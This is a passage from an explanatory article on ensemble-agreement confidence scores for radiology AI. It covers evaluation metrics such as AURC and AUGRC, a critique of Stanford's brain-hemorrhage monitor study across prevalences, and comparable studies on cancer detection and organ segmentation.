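To test a score, researchers need scans with known diagnoses. They mark each primary result as right or wrong and check whether the wrong results have scores that indicate lower confidence.

The error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong result has a score indicating more doubt than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

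The two summary scores that Fang and colleagues used to compare their ensembles are also areas under curves. These scores include predictive values, so they depend on how often the primary model is wrong. Suppose a flag appears on 60% of wrong results and 10% of right ones. If 20% of results are wrong, 60% of flags are justified, but that share falls to 11% if only 2% of results are wrong.

A risk-coverage curve is closer to the decision a hospital has to make. The software sorts the scans by confidence score, highest first, keeps the AI result for the first k of n scans, and defers the rest to a radiologist. Coverage is k ÷ n, the share of scans kept. Selective risk is the share of kept results that are wrong or, for outlines, the average of 1 − Dice among those kept. If the score works, risk falls as coverage falls. With five votes, the curve has at most six points because scans with the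 same agreement level must be kept or deferred together.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over every possible k, and lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that it gives too much weight to confident errors. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of kept errors by all n scans instead of by the k scans kept. A set of five scans with one wrong result shows the difference:

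| Position of the wrong result, from most to least confident | Error-detection AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| First | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Moving the error from fifth place to third adds 0.12 to the AURC, and moving it from third to first adds 0.30. Each move adds 0.08 to the AUGRC.

For outlines, risk-coverage curves have the advantage of not requiring a cutoff between right and wrong. They also reflect the size of a mistake. Zenk and colleagues give an example of four outlines with risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Swapping the first two in the confidence ranking changes a rank correlation as much as swapping the last two. But the first swap raises the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.335 to 0.435, while the second raises it only to 0.336.

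Researchers disagree about whether the evaluation of a confidence score should also reflect the primary model's accuracy. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer the AUROC because a more accurate model gets a lower risk-coverage curve even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Zenk and colleagues want accuracy included because a hospital cares about the errors that remain.

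The dispute mostly disappears for a monitoring ensemble, because the monitor doesn't change the primary model's answers and accuracy is therefore the same whichever score the hospital tries. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proved that, at equal accuracy, one score has a better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has a better risk-coverage curve throughout. If the curves cross, the areas under them can still favor different scores, and comparisons between hospitals with different error rates remain difficult.

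Combining scans from several hospitals can also make a score look better than it is. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested prostate outlines from five sites where the average Dice score ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. A score could do well on the combined set by recognizing which site a scan came from, without finding the bad outlines within any site. Two scores based on the whole image did better on the combined set than within sites. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, because a service that reads for several hospitals benefits from knowing which ones have the most failures. A radiologist at one of those hospitals needs the within-site figure.

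## Setting the flag: the brain hemorrhage study

To use agreement as a warning, someone has to choose the level below which a case is flagged. The most detailed account of that choice comes from Stanford, where Fang and colleagues ran their five submodels alongside two hemorrhage detectors and checked how often each detector was right at each level of agreement.

The test set held 2,919 head CTs, 1,315 with a hemorrhage and 1,604 without. Patients ranged in age from about two months to 104 years, with a median of 67. One primary model was the FDA-cleared black box, which outputs yes or no. The other was the open-source runner-up from the RSNA competition. It uses one network to extract features from each slice and further networks to combine them into an answer for the whole scan. Most of what follows is about the cleared tool because it is the kind of product a hospital buys.

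### Three levels of confidence

The monitor sorts the primary model's results into increased, similar and decreased confidence, and flags only those with decreased confidence. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, describes the three groups as green, yellow and red.

To set the thresholds, the Stanford team looked at the primary model's accuracy at each agreement level and asked expert radiologists for their assessment. Results in the green group had to be right significantly more often than the tool's results as a whole, and results in the red group significantly less often. The team did this separately for positive and negative results. For negative results, it ended up with a very strict rule:

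| Submodels that also answer "no hemorrhage" | Agreement level | Confidence in the tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Increased |
| 1 to 4 | 20% to 80% | Similar |
| 0 | 0% | Decreased (flag) |

The man who fell had a "no hemorrhage" result with an agreement level of 20%. Under the Stanford thresholds, his radiologist would see yellow and get no flag. The screen would turn red only if all five submodels contradicted the tool.

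The team also tried a looser rule that put negative results with 40% agreement or less in the red group. They report that this increased unnecessary reviews and reduced the relative gain in accuracy. The second result is puzzling because the team assumes that a radiologist corrects every error in the red group, so flagging more results can only increase the number of errors corrected. The statement makes sense if it refers to the gain per unnecessary review.

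One weakness is that the team chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same 2,919 scans. The thresholds had to produce a gap in accuracy between green and red, so the gap on these scans is probably a bit larger than it would be on new ones. Applying the same thresholds to the open-source model was only a partial check because the patients were the same.

### Right and wrong results

Setting the three groups aside for a moment, the simplest way to see what agreement is worth is to separate the scans on which all five submodels agreed with the cleared tool from the rest:

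| Agreement with the cleared tool | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (100%) | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Less than full (0% to 80%) | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

The tool was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one submodel disagreed. A radiologist who took a second look at all 1,302 of those scans, 45% of the test set, would review 454 of the 592 errors, or 77%. But the tool had read about two thirds of those scans correctly. No agreement threshold would flag the other 138 errors, because all the submodels agreed on them.

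The preprint also divides its counts into positive and negative cases, and here the labels are ambiguous. "Positive" could mean that the patient had a hemorrhage or that the tool reported one. Under the first reading the tool rarely misses a bleed and often raises a false positive; under the second it is the other way round. The totals settle it. The right results consist of 783 positive and 1,544 negative cases, and the wrong results of 60 positive and 532 negative cases:

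| | If "positive" means the patient's diagnosis | If "positive" means the tool's result | Actual test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a hemorrhage | 783 + 60 = 843 | 783 + 532 = 1,315 | 1,315 |
| Scans without one | 1,544 + 532 = 2,076 | 1,544 + 60 = 1,604 | 1,604 |

Only the second reading fits. Carey also reports that the tool's negative results were right 93% of the time at 15% prevalence and 98% of the time at 5%. The second reading gives the same figures, whereas the first would give about 98% and 99.5%.

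The tool therefore missed 532 hemorrhages and produced 60 false positives, so nine in ten of its errors were misses. Its sensitivity was 59.5% (783 of 1,315) and its specificity was 96.3% (1,544 of 1,604).

Broken down by agreement as well, the counts look like this, with the right results rounded:

| Tool's result | Agreement | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage | Full | about 630 | 21 |
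| Hemorrhage | Less than full | about 150 | 39 |
| No hemorrhage | Full | about 850 | 117 |
| No hemorrhage | Less than full | about 700 | 415 |

Disagreement occurred on 78% of the missed bleeds and 65% of the false positives, but also on about a fifth of the correct positive results and 45% of the correct negative ones. The submodels often detected blood where the tool correctly found none, which is largely why flags on negative results work less well.

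### The same disagreement at three prevalences

No hospital department at Stanford looks like the test set, in which 45% of scans showed a bleed. Among 8,935 head CTs that the hospital reviewed between July and November 2024, the share was 16.7%. Outpatients were at 9.1%, between the emergency department (6.5%) and the inpatient wards (34.8%). The team therefore resampled its scans to imitate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. (The sampling formula in the preprint would actually produce 23% in place of 30%, but the published results fit 30%, so the slip seems to be in the description.)

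Since the models' answers stay the same under resampling, the counts are enough to work out the effect of prevalence. For positive results at a given level of agreement:

share that are right = prevalence × a ÷ [prevalence × a + (1 − prevalence) × b]

Here a is the share of all patients with a hemorrhage who get a positive result at that level of agreement, and b is the share of all patients without one who do. For full agreement, a is 630 ÷ 1,315, or 47.9%, and b is 21 ÷ 1,604, or 1.3%. At 5% prevalence, the formula gives 66%. The same method works for negative results with the roles reversed. All the figures in this table are calculations from the test-set counts, not published results:

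| Prevalence | Positive results right: all | Full agreement | Less than full | Negative results right: all | Full agreement | Less than full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 94% | 67% | 85% | 93% | 76% |
| 15% | 74% | 87% | 46% | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| 5% | 46% | 66% | 20% | 98% | 99% | 96% |

At 5% prevalence, a positive result is correct about half the time. It is correct about two times in three when all five submodels agree with it, but only one time in five when at least one disagrees. This difference is useful to a radiologist, although the term "increased confidence" overstates the reliability of a group in which a third of the results are wrong.

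Negative results hardly move. Disagreement lowers the chance that a negative result is right from 98% to 96%, so a radiologist who treated every dissent as a warning would be chasing results that are almost always correct. Suppose that the man who fell had a 5% chance of a bleed before the tool ran. A negative result with full agreement brings this down to about 0.9%, and a negative result with some disagreement brings it to about 3.7%. Even with the disagreement, he is less likely to have a bleed than he was at the start. (The figure covers everything from one dissenting submodel to five, and his risk with four dissenting is presumably higher.)

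At 30% prevalence, by contrast, nearly one in four negative results with any disagreement among submodels is wrong, compared with one in fifteen of those with full agreement.

The press coverage mixes up the prevalence in each department. Carey assigns 30% to emergency settings, 15% to inpatients and 5% to outpatients. Stanford's own count puts the inpatient wards close to 30% and the emergency department close to 5%. A hospital that followed the article would expect flags on negative results to work best in the emergency department, where they work worst. David Larson, one of the study's senior authors, told Hall (2026), in *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*, that radiologists evaluating an AI model should consider a condition's prevalence and its effect on the model. They should also consider how prevalence affects the monitor.

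### What the published gains count

The team's headline results for the cleared tool are about positive results that fell into the red group. They compare a gain in accuracy with a false-alarm rate:

| Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% |

Carey gives the journal version's largest gain as 38.57%. Fang and colleagues conclude in their policy brief that for positive results the benefits "substantially outweigh false-alarm rates across all prevalence levels".

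The 38% gain and the 0.14% figure for false alarms appear to have different denominators, so they probably shouldn't be read as a ratio of 270 to 1.

The 38% gain must refer to positive results alone, because the tool is right on about 94% of all scans at 5% prevalence, and that figure can't rise by 38%. The share of positive results that are correct can rise by that much, from 46% to 63%. Larson told Carey that these accuracies were "essentially, PPV and NPV", the positive and negative predictive values.

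The false-alarm rate seems to be a percentage of all scans. The preprint defines it as "the percentage of unnecessary reviews of correctly labeled cases", which doesn't specify the denominator. But because the team resampled the same scans, the share of correctly detected bleeds that get flagged has to stay about the same at every prevalence. That share is 5.0%, 5.0% and 4.7% if the published rates are percentages of all scans, compared with 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.3% if they are percentages of positive results. Percentages of all correctly read scans would fit nearly as well and would change the results below only slightly.

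With both figures converted to counts per 10,000 scans, the comparison looks less lopsided. This is again a calculation:

| Per 10,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 2,048 | 1,211 | 653 |
| False positives among them | 262 | 318 | 355 |
| False positives with a flag | 84 | 98 | 113 |
| Correct positives with a flag (false alarms) | 89 | 45 | 14 |
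| Share of flags that are justified | 49% | 69% | 89% |

At 5% prevalence the flag does well, with about eight justified flags for each false alarm. At 30% there is about one false alarm for every error found. That may still be worthwhile if a second look takes a minute, but it is hard to say that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks.

The flag appears on roughly a third of the false positives in every column of the table, but the gain grows from 4.7% to 38% as prevalence falls. Correct positive results become scarcer, so each corrected error counts for more. Over all 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence, accuracy rises from 94.4% to 95.6%.

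About 19 of the 60 false positives in the test set, or roughly a third, were flagged. All three published gains depend on those 19 scans, resampled in different proportions. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of false positives that get a flag is 21% to 44%. That uncertainty alone would put the gain at 5% prevalence anywhere between about 25% and 53%.

### Why negative results are harder

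Fang and colleagues report modest gains for negative results at higher prevalences, but say that at low prevalence, excessive false alarms often outweigh the improvement. Larson told Carey that 30% prevalence offered the best balance.

If a hospital flagged every negative result with less than full agreement, then per 10,000 scans at 30% prevalence it would flag about 950 missed bleeds and about 3,000 correct results, which are false alarms. At 5% prevalence, it would flag about 160 missed bleeds and raise over 4,100 false alarms, or 26 for each missed bleed. Nearly half of all negative results would then have a flag, and radiologists would probably learn to ignore it. The Stanford rule, which requires all five submodels to contradict the tool, avoids most of these false alarms but doesn't flag a missed bleed if even one submodel also missed it.

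Whether false alarms "outweigh" the benefit depends on how much each matters, and the study doesn't put a value on either. A missed hemorrhage can kill the patient, while a false alarm means some extra attention to a scan the radiologist is already reading, so weighting them equally would underrate the monitor. A hospital could reasonably accept five or ten false alarms for each bleed. Twenty-six is more doubtful, mainly because so many false alarms would make radiologists pay less attention to the next flag.

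So the monitor works best for false positives, the error that radiologists are better placed to notice without it. When the AI misses a hemorrhage, its result doesn't direct the radiologist to the bleed. A positive result already draws attention to the scan, often to particular slices, and the radiologist can see whether the bright area is blood.

### A tool that missed four bleeds in ten

A sensitivity of 59.5% is very low for a commercial product. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, found a pooled sensitivity of 90.7% for FDA-approved hemorrhage tools, and Alhasan and colleagues had earlier reported 89.9% for commercial tools. Individual hospitals often measure lower sensitivity than the pooled figures, but not close to 60%. At Emory University, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025),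 in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, measured 81.5% for a tool whose FDA clearance reported 93.6%. For *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), a Korean emergency department ran four products on the same 436 patients, and each found at least 85% of the bleeds. The study closest in size, *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, covered 2,960 scans, and its tool made 121 errors, 20 of them missed bleeds. The tool at Stanford made 592 errors on slightly fewer scans.

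| Source | Scans or studies | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford test set (calculated) | 2,919 scans | 59.5% |
| Chavoshi and colleagues | 48,208 scans | 81.5% |
| *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* | 436 scans, four tools | 85% to 92% |
| Antulov and colleagues | 844 scans | 87.3% |
| Alhasan and colleagues | Pooled commercial tools | 89.9% |
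| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Pooled FDA-approved tools, 15 studies | 90.7% |
| *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* | 2,960 scans | 93.6% |

The choice of patients may explain part of the gap. Many evaluations leave out difficult scans. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded studies of postoperative, chronic and follow-up scans, and the Korean hospital went from 615 scans to 436 after removing follow-ups, metal artifacts, bleeds of mixed age and several other groups. The Stanford test set is unlikely to be a series of consecutive patients, since its prevalence is almost three times the hospital's usual rate. If it contains many old or tiny bleeds, a low sensitivity is less surprising.

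Still, patient mix would have to differ greatly to explain the gap. At Emory the tool found 86.8% of acute bleeds, 69.2% of subacute ones and 66.8% of chronic ones. Even if every patient had a chronic bleed, that tool would probably do better than the cleared tool did at Stanford. The Stanford product may have been weak, an old version, or badly suited to the local scanners. It is hard to tell because the manufacturer keeps its design and training data secret.

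The low sensitivity affects how far the results apply elsewhere, because there are more errors for a monitor to catch when the primary model makes more of them. At 5% prevalence, the cleared tool misses about 202 bleeds per 10,000 scans, while a tool with the pooled sensitivity of 90.7% would miss about 47. Even if the submodels disagreed with the better tool on the same share of its misses, a flag on a negative result would be far less likely to mark a real miss. That share would probably be smaller, because the bleeds that a good tool misses are likely to be hard for the submodels too.

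Low sensitivity also inflates the relative gain for positive results, because that gain is the number of corrected false positives divided by the number of correct positives. If a tool with 90.7% sensitivity produced the same false positives and got the same flags, the same number of errors would be corrected, but the gain at 5% prevalence would be about 25% instead of 38%.

The cleared tool's specificity of 96.3% is close to the 95.8% that Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated for FDA-approved tools. Its false positive rate is therefore fairly typical, so the case for flagging positive results is the part of the study most likely to apply to another product.

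### The assumed second look

The team ran the models on scans it had already collected, and no radiologist saw a flag during the study. The team assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a flagged scan would always reach the right diagnosis, so all the published gains are upper limits in this respect.

Radiologists do make mistakes on hemorrhages, and AI doesn't reliably prevent them. *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, an article in Radiology Business, describes a prospective study of an Aidoc tool at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, covering nearly 10,000 head CTs in 2021. With the tool, radiologists detected bleeds less accurately, and their reports on positive scans took longer. The study had no monitor, so it can't show what a flag would have done, but it is a reason to account for radiologists' errors when calculating the benefit of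 a combined system.

The Stanford study also compares the tool alone with the tool plus a perfect reviewer for flagged cases. In practice, a radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not. At 5% prevalence, 113 false positives per 10,000 scans would get a flag, but the radiologist would have dismissed some of them anyway. In Denmark, even a first-year resident had about a third as many false positives as the tool. A flag helps only when it improves the radiologist's reading, and a retrospective study can't measure how often that happens.

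### Large bleeds and look-alikes

To find out what makes the submodels agree, the team annotated 281 of the scans in detail. Of these, 210 showed a hemorrhage, including 88 with bleeding in several compartments, 50 with blood in the space around the brain and 35 with blood under its outer membrane. The other 71 scans showed no hemorrhage. The team had chosen 43 of them because they contained something that looks like one, such as a calcification or a tumor, and the remaining 28 were normal.

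The team also measured the volume of the bleeds. An existing network drew initial outlines, a radiology resident marked its mistakes, and a trained researcher corrected them by hand.

The team then trained a classifier to predict from a scan's characteristics whether all five submodels would agree with the tool. Its inputs included the volume and type of the bleed, the patient's age and sex, the size and position of the head, and the scanner's maker and settings. They used Shapley analysis to measure how much each input pushed the prediction toward or away from full agreement.

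Full agreement tended to occur with large hemorrhages, and disagreement or errors with small hemorrhages and look-alike findings. Other hospitals have similarly found that detection tools miss small bleeds more often. The Emory tool found 95.9% of bleeds over 10 millimeters but 75.2% of small ones. In the Korean comparison, the four products missed no large bleeds but missed 17% to 35% of small ones. The median volume was 0.3 to 0.73 milliliters for missed bleeds and 15.5 to 16.7 milliliters for detected ones. The article prints these volumes in cubic millimeters, but the unit must be milliliters, because a bleed of 0.3 cubic millimeters would be smaller than one voxel in a typical head CT with 4-millimeter slices.

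Submodels tend to disagree about findings like the thin streak of blood in the man who fell, so there is some chance his scan would get a yellow or red signal. But all of them can also miss a small bleed, in which case the signal would be green.

The 281 scans are not a representative sample of patients, so they can't be used to estimate how often each feature causes disagreement. The team chose most of the negative scans because they contained findings that resemble bleeds, and only two of the 210 bleeds were confined to the ventricles. If a feature hardly varies within the set, the analysis can't show that it matters, even if it has a large effect in clinical practice.

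Fang and colleagues also found that the monitor performed differently by gender, age and race, which they attribute to some groups being too rare in the training data or to differences between the training and test patients. A threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms overall may therefore give too many in one group and miss more errors in another. A hospital would have to check its threshold for each group, which takes many more labeled scans than a single overall check.

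### Later monitors from the same lab

The Stanford lab has since tried two other ways to monitor a closed product. One targets missed findings, the weak spot of the five-submodel design. In *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, Carey describes a large model that the lab trained on its own CT scans and the radiologists' reports. The model checks commercial tools, including a hemorrhage detector, for findings they missed. Training it requires no structured labels, which removes much of the labor of building a separate ensemble for each task, and it can check a new scan before the report is finished.

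The other method doesn't use submodels. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) feed the tool the same scan 19 times, once unchanged and 18 times with small alterations. They use six kinds of alteration, including rotation, added noise and motion blur, each at three strengths that a radiologist judged realistic. The software combines the 19 probabilities using weights learned from labeled scans, giving less weight to alterations that make the tool unreliable.

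On hemorrhages, the new method reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.051 to 0.029. Averaging three separately trained networks, which would require access to the product's internals, reduced it to 0.031. On pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, the new method reduced a much larger gap from 0.239 to 0.109, while averaging the three networks reduced it to 0.224. The scores still ranked scans with the condition above scans without it about as well as before, so the method mainly brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

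Le and colleagues used their own networks as stand-ins for commercial products. Their method needs a probability from the tool, but the FDA-cleared tool in the hemorrhage study returned only yes or no. A hospital could still change the scan and count how often such a tool's answer changes. That would test whether the tool is consistent, not whether it is correct, since a tool can miss the same bleed 19 times in a row.

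## Evidence from cancer detection and organ outlining

The Stanford monitor's submodels were separate from the product they checked, whereas in most studies of other tasks the submodels are part of the diagnostic tool itself. These studies cover more diseases and hospitals than the hemorrhage study, but they provide little evidence of how well an ensemble would catch mistakes in another developer's product.

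### Three cancers

In *Prediction Variability to Identify Reduced AI Performance in Cancer Diagnosis*, Alves, Bosma and colleagues (2023) studied three publicly available algorithms: one that detects pancreatic cancer on CT, one that detects prostate cancer on MRI, and one that predicts whether a lung nodule on CT is malignant. The training sets contained 18,022 images in total, and the test sets contained 838. For each test case, they measured how much the submodels' predictions varied, then classified cases with little variation as certain and the rest as uncertain.

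When 80% of cases were counted as certain, accuracy was 21 to 29 percentage points higher for those cases than for the uncertain ones. The gap appeared in all three tasks, so it is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm or one kind of scan.

However, a hospital would gain much less than 21 to 29 points by removing the uncertain cases. Accuracy in the certain group was only 4 to 6 points higher than in the whole test set. Certain cases make up four fifths of that set, so removing the rest can raise accuracy by only a fifth of the gap between the two groups.

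For the lung nodules, the team also compared the algorithm with 11 clinical readers (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Nodules | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80% (76–85%) | 78% (70–87%) |
| Uncertain | 50% (37–64%) | 68% (60–76%) |

On the uncertain nodules, the AI did no better than chance. The clinicians also found these nodules harder, so part of the problem was in the images. But their accuracy fell by 10 points and the AI's by 30, which suggests that much of the AI's drop came from the model itself.

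If the AI was again certain about 80% of the nodules, these figures give a rough estimate of 74% accuracy for the AI alone and 76% for the clinicians alone. If the AI deferred to the clinicians on the uncertain nodules, accuracy would be about 78%. This small gain over the clinicians alone is unreliable, because the AI's lead on the nodules it was certain about was not statistically significant. The larger benefit is the saving in work, since the clinicians would read only one nodule in five.

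### Leaving the certain prostate scans to the AI

Fransen and colleagues simulated this division of labor for prostate MRI. They used the same prostate algorithm as Alves and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence about it. The algorithm's 15 submodels come from five cross-validation folds with three training runs each. All 7,756 training examinations came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

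The test data covered 1,612 patient visits at three other hospitals. The AI had to detect clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer above the lowest biopsy grade. Radiologists had rated each scan on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion, and the team counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a positive reading.

The team ranked the visits by the spread (standard deviation) of the submodels' predictions. It gave the AI sole responsibility for the most certain 10%, then 20%, and so on, and kept the radiologists' original readings for the rest. This goes further than the Stanford design, which flags scans but still has a radiologist read every one. Here, nobody would look at a scan if the submodels agreed on it, whether they agreed on cancer or on no cancer.

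The team would accept some extra biopsies in return for a lighter workload, so it allowed the AI's specificity to be lower than the radiologists' by a margin of either 0.05 or 0.10. It accepted no loss of sensitivity, and counted a reduction in workload as a success only if the combined pathway had significantly higher sensitivity than the radiologists alone.

| | University Medical Center Groningen | Martini Ziekenhuis | Trondheim University Hospital |
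|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 689 | 723 | 200 |
| Visits with significant cancer | 175 | 181 | 55 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 83% | 86% | 95% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 58% | 54% | 78% |
| Workload reduction at the 0.10 margin | 20% | 10% | None significant |
| Workload reduction at the 0.05 margin | None significant | None significant | None significant |

The looser margin could add many false positives. At University Medical Center Groningen, it lets specificity fall from 58% to 48%, which means up to 51 more false positives among the 514 visits without significant cancer, while radiologists have about 138 fewer scans to read. At Martini, it allows up to 54 more false positives, and radiologists have about 72 fewer scans to read. A false positive can send a man to a biopsy he doesn't need, so the trade-off at Martini looks poor.

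The margin also makes higher sensitivity easier to achieve, because any reader who is allowed to call more scans positive will find more cancers. The radiologists would also have found more if the team had counted a rating of 3 as positive.

Other choices worked against the AI. Men with a rating of 1 or 2 didn't have a biopsy, and the team counted them as free of significant cancer. If the AI detected a cancer that the radiologist had missed in one of these men, the detection counted as a false positive.

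The result from Trondheim is weak evidence either way. Radiologists there missed only about three of the 55 cancers. Even if the AI had found all three and missed no others, a simple one-sided paired test would have given a p-value of 0.125. With so few patients and such accurate radiologists, the test could not have shown a statistically significant improvement.

Fransen and colleagues compare their result with that of a mammography screening study, in which a similar approach cut the workload by 63%. They suggest the results may differ because their own patients already had a suspected cancer. They also note that the European Union's AI Act allows autonomous AI in medicine only in a few exceptional cases.

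### Why each hospital needed its own threshold

In a separate experiment, the team looked for the best threshold at each hospital. It compared two scores from the ensemble, the spread of the 15 predictions and the distance of their mean from 0.5. The AUROC in this table measures how well the AI ranked patients with cancer above those without it among the certain cases:

| | University Medical Center Groningen | Martini Ziekenhuis | Trondheim University Hospital |
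|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: threshold | 0.094 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Spread: share of visits called certain | 33% | 34% | 31% |
| Spread: AUROC | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Mean: threshold (distance from 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mean: share of visits called certain | 67% | 66% | 63% |
| Mean: AUROC | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| p-value for the difference in AUROC | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

About a third of the visits at each hospital had a spread low enough to count as certain, but the threshold in Trondheim was less than half that at the other two hospitals because the submodels agreed more closely on the Trondheim scans. Using Trondheim's threshold in Groningen would make fewer scans count as certain, and using Groningen's in Trondheim would let the AI read more scans alone than the hospital intended.

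Several differences between the hospitals could explain this. The training scans came from Siemens scanners, as did all of Trondheim's scans and 84% of those at University Medical Center Groningen, whereas Martini used only Philips scanners. The manufacturer can't fully explain this, because Groningen's threshold was close to Martini's. Fransen and colleagues also suggest that Trondheim's images were better, because its scanner averaged more repeated measurements to reduce noise, or that its cases were easier. The radiologists' results in Trondheim fit either explanation.

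The types of cases the AI was certain about also differed between hospitals. In the workload simulation, 77% of the scans that the AI read alone at University Medical Center Groningen had a PI-RADS rating of 3 or higher, which normally leads to a biopsy, compared with 67% at Martini and 15% in Trondheim. The same rule would therefore have the AI mostly clearing unsuspicious scans in Trondheim and mostly deciding about visible lesions in Groningen. A hospital that adopts such a rule should check which patients the rule selects as well as how many.

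The thresholds for the mean varied only from 0.29 to 0.32. Fransen and colleagues conclude that hospitals need their own thresholds. Judging by these numbers, that applies much more to the spread than to the mean, although three hospitals are too few to be sure.

### Spread against the mean

The spread had a higher AUROC than the mean at two of the three hospitals, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison also favored the spread because only a third of the visits counted as certain under it, compared with two thirds under the mean. A stricter selection should contain fewer difficult cases, whichever score is used. A fairer test would have selected the same number of patients with each score.

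The two scores also classed many of the same visits as certain. Of the visits classed as certain by the spread, 92% at University Medical Center Groningen, 87% at Martini and 81% in Trondheim were also classed as certain by the mean. Fransen and colleagues explain that a mean close to 0 or 1 requires nearly all submodels to give similar predictions, which keeps the spread small.

Much of this overlap would occur by chance. About two thirds of all visits had a mean that counted as certain, so even two unrelated scores would overlap by 63% to 67%. The scores are clearly related, but in 8% to 19% of the cases where the submodels agreed, the mean was too close to 0.5 to count as certain. The submodels all scored these scans as borderline, and a hospital that used only the spread would leave them to the AI.

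### Kidney tumor outlines

When a model outlines a structure, a person can respond to a flag by correcting the outline instead of making a new diagnosis. Gottlich and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained nnU-Net to outline kidney tumors on MRI and, separately, on CT. Each version averaged five fold models to produce the final outline. The threshold for a flag was 0.825 on MRI and 0.90 on CT.

The study tested each version on 50 scans from the same source as the training scans. It then ran the CT version on 300 scans from KiTS21, a public dataset with a different mix of patients. The training scans showed tumors in patients who later had the whole kidney removed, and the median tumor volume was 213 milliliters. KiTS21 includes patients who lost only part of a kidney, and its median is 67 milliliters. All of its scans show the same early phase of contrast enhancement, while the training scans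 show a mix of phases.

With the median of the ten pairwise Dice scores as the agreement score, the results were:

| Test set | Scans flagged | Mean Dice, all scans | Mean Dice, flagged | Mean Dice, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| CT | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| KiTS21 | 122 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The KiTS21 result is the most encouraging. The model did much worse on the unfamiliar scans, but the flagged share rose from 16% to 41%, and the unflagged outlines were nearly as good as those on familiar CT scans. The flagged tumors tended to be smaller than those in the training set. A hospital that saw a similar jump in its flag rate would have a warning of distribution shift before anyone had drawn a reference outline. It should probably retrain the model at that point, because it would have to review two in five scans.

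The number of scans flagged for review depended heavily on how the team summarized the ten Dice scores. Using the lowest score instead of the median raised the number of flags from 8 to 20 on MRI, from 8 to 12 on CT and from 122 to 162 on KiTS21. Every scan flagged by the median is also flagged by the minimum, so we can use the published averages to estimate the mean Dice of the additional outlines, which is about 0.8 in all three test sets. Most of the extra review would therefore go to outlines that need little correction, although a few bad ones could be among them.

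The thresholds have a weak basis. They come from published figures for agreement between human experts, and the MRI threshold is the average of two values from 17 patients with Wilms tumor, a kidney cancer that mainly affects children. The Mayo patients were adults. There is also no strong reason for submodels to agree as closely as people do. Models trained on largely the same labels can agree more closely than two experts and still be wrong. The team recommends that users measure expert agreement on their own task and try several thresholds.

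### Comparing warnings across organs

Zenk and colleagues tested whether agreement between outlines is a better warning than the alternatives. Their main test used five public collections of three-dimensional scans, four of which included a deliberate distribution shift:

| Task | Test scans | Shift from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor, MRI | 100 | More low-grade tumors |
| Heart, MRI | 450 | Scanners from other manufacturers |
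| Prostate, MRI | 92 | Other hospitals |
| COVID-19 lesions, CT | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumor, CT | 122 | None |

The researchers trained 25 networks for each task, with five random starts on each of five folds. This let them repeat the comparison five times and see how much the results depended on the training data.

Average pairwise Dice among five separately initialized networks was the best warning overall. Average pairwise Dice among repeated runs of one network, with some of its connections randomly switched off each time, was a close second. The second method needs only one training run, so it is a reasonable substitute for developers who can't train five networks, but it can't be used with a closed product.

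Other warnings were less consistent. A network trained to predict the Dice score from the scan and outline often came third, but it did badly on COVID-19 lesions and on the prostate, which had only 26 training scans. The average entropy of a single network's output clearly beat a random ranking only on the heart and prostate.

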